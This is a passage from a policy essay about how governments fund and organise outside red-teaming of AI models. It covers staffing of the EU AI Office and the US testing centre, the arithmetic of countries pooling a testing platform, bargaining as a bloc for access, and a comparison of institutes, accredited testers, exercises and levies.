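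The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, a House committee advanced his bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The institute and Obernolte both want a larger centre, so their estimates may be high, but even the minimal version costs more than the centre now gets.

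The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act as well as studying models. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts that unit, which evaluates models, at 36 people. It and the unit for regulation and compliance make up the 71 people in the table, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

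Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If that target covers the same two units, the planned posts would bring them to about 111 people, about 49 short. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that found limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

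More money wouldn't solve the EU AI Office's hiring problems by itself. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, describes salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, a process that takes months, and candidates who accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute pays more than normal civil service rates and can hire people from almost anywhere for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. Any other region that sets up a joint body will face the same pressure to share out posts by country, and should resist it for technical jobs.

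### The arithmetic of pooling

The simplest reason to share testing is that few small countries could afford anything like £66 million a year. As a hypothetical example, in any currency, if ten countries wanted to test AI applications separately, each would spend 2 million a year on a platform (isolated computers, software that runs attacks and records the results, and people to maintain it) and 0.3 million on local testers.

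If the ten countries work separately, they spend 10 × (2 + 0.3) = 23 million. If they share one platform, they spend 2 million on it, 3 million on local testing and, say, 3 million on coordination, or 8 million in total. Sharing saves 15 million, about 65 per cent. In general, n countries save (n − 1) × P − C, where P is the cost of a platform and C is the cost of coordination. The formula leaves out local testing because its cost is the same either way.

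Under this formula, pooling can lose money when few countries join. Two countries with the same costs would save 2 million on the second platform but spend 3 million on coordination, losing 1 million. Coordination may also get more expensive as members join. Ten countries form 45 pairs, and if each pair needed 0.4 million a year to settle differences over data protection, secrecy and language, coordination would cost 18 million and cancel the whole saving.

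Free software also reduces the saving from a shared platform. AISI publishes many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, and the institutes in the joint multilingual test added their datasets to Moonshot. If such tools brought the cost of a national platform down to 0.3 million, ten countries would save 2.7 million by sharing one but spend 3 million on coordination, so they would do better to use the free tools separately and meet once a year.

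The comparison also assumes that every country would otherwise have built its own platform. If only three of the ten would have done so, separate spending would come to 6.9 million, and the pooled version would cost 1.1 million more. That may still be a good use of money, since seven more countries would get testing, but governments would have to justify the extra expense. A rich member that had to pay more than 40 per cent of the 5 million in shared costs would also spend less by building its own platform.

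Pooling can also make testing worse. If one team has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, two independent teams have an 84 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it. Countries that share a single team of testers as well as a platform lose that higher chance, and a developer that learns the team's methods can prepare for all ten countries' tests at once. Sharing the machines and the legal agreements but keeping several teams is safer.

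A shared platform would also be a target for theft, because it would hold working attacks on many products, some of them unrepaired. Attackers have already stolen a key from METR, an evaluator. Separate national stores aren't necessarily safer. If each of the ten countries keeps a full copy of the findings and each copy has a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year (also hypothetical), the chance that at least one is stolen is about 18 per cent. A sensible platform would store attacks under code numbers, leave the text with the team that wrote it, and delete the text once a repair holds. Deletion won't work for model weaknesses that nobody can fully repair, so testers should keep those attacks on machines with no internet connection.

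### Bargaining as a bloc

A frontier developer can ignore a request from a country with a few million people much more easily than one from the European Union. The EU also has legal powers to request information. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that this set went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

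Christoph sees another advantage in acting as a bloc. The Commission enforces the rules for these models directly, which avoids the slow and inconsistent enforcement that resulted when regulators in 27 countries shared responsibility for the EU's data protection law.

Still, Europe's large market hasn't brought it earlier access, and ENISA got to test Mythos 5 well after the British institute did. Britain has a smaller market and no law that compels access, but it has testers whose findings developers want. The EU's legal powers also have gaps. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, so it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

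A testing body without legal power depends on the goodwill of companies, as Britain seems to have found when it reportedly lost access to Mythos 5.1. An ASEAN network would be in a weaker position, because it would have no law behind it and, so far, has no established team. Its eleven member governments could still agree to buy AI services only from developers that let the network test their systems, so a developer that refused would lose government contracts. Developers would have to believe the threat, though, and some members might prefer to have the best model even if it is untested. The network could begin with open models, which it can test without permission, and build a record that makes companies want to cooperate.

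Companies object that every new authority may want its own test. If ten authorities each tested a model for ten working days, one after another, the tests would take 100 working days, nearly as long as the five months between Claude Fable 5 and version 5.2. Much of the work would be repeated. Mutual recognition, as in TIBER-EU, would remove most of the repeated security tests, and the ten teams could run their language tests at the same time under one access agreement. That agreement is probably the most useful thing a bloc can offer a developer, because the developer would negotiate access once instead of ten times.

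### Four ways to organise testing

Governments that want outside red-teaming can set up a public institute, accredit private testers, hold periodic exercises, or give grants, possibly funded by a levy on developers.

| Design | Cost | Independence | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | High and permanent, £66 million a year in Britain | Strong towards developers, weaker towards its own government | Best, if developers trust it or a law compels them | Days to weeks per model, after years of hiring |
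| Accredited private testers | Developers pay for tests, the public pays for oversight | Depends on who assigns the testers | Good, if the rules specify it | Many tests at once, after accreditation |
| Periodic exercises | Low per event | Good when a public body picks testers and publishes results | Usually released or simulated products | Slow, perhaps once a year |
| Grants or levies | Flexible, with little administration for small grants | Good if developers don't choose the recipients | None by themselves | Months to award, longer for results |

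A public institute is the only one of the four that can easily use classified information about attackers, and it can keep the same experts from one model to the next, but it is also exposed to politics. ABC News reports that the American centre has had no permanent leader since the summer of 2026, and that its officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear the government could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, though others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

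The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment. According to a Council of the EU document, the Office doesn't have to meet the independence requirements that apply to national market surveillance authorities. A regional body with several governments on its board would be harder for any one of them to control, but it might take longer to publish embarrassing findings.

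Private testers would spread the work among more organisations. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, argues that regulators will need to accredit testers if red-teaming is to earn the credibility of other outside audits. The rules should set standards for experience, conflicts of interest and access, but Ee and colleagues warn against prescribing methods, which may soon be obsolete. The weak point is that if developers can choose any accredited tester, testers will compete to be easy to work with. The authority could instead assign testers from a list, perhaps by lottery among those with the right skills, and the developer would still pay.

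Periodic exercises are best for finding local harms and unfamiliar failures, and for teaching people how AI fails, but they happen too rarely to check each new model. A country with very little money could reasonably start with one, provided it also pays someone to follow up on the findings with developers for the next year.

Grants suit questions that no customer would pay to answer. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). But a grant doesn't give a researcher access to an unreleased model, and public grant programmes can also depend on the companies' money. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the British institute's research on alignment, and Microsoft contributed too (UK government's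 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). That money isn't for red-teaming, and it may well support good research. But an institute that also tests OpenAI's models would be in a stronger position if the company had no choice about paying.

Under a levy, taxpayers would pay nothing, and no company could stop paying because it disliked a report. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision. At a hypothetical rate of 0.01 per cent of worldwide turnover, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion would pay €5 million a year. Ten such companies would pay €50 million, slightly more than the AI Office's €46.5 million. A small country couldn't easily collect such a levy from a foreign company, but a bloc might.

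Governments can combine these designs, for instance by using a levy to fund an institute that also accredits private testers. Such an institute shouldn't compete with those testers for paid work, because it would be deciding which of its competitors could stay in business.
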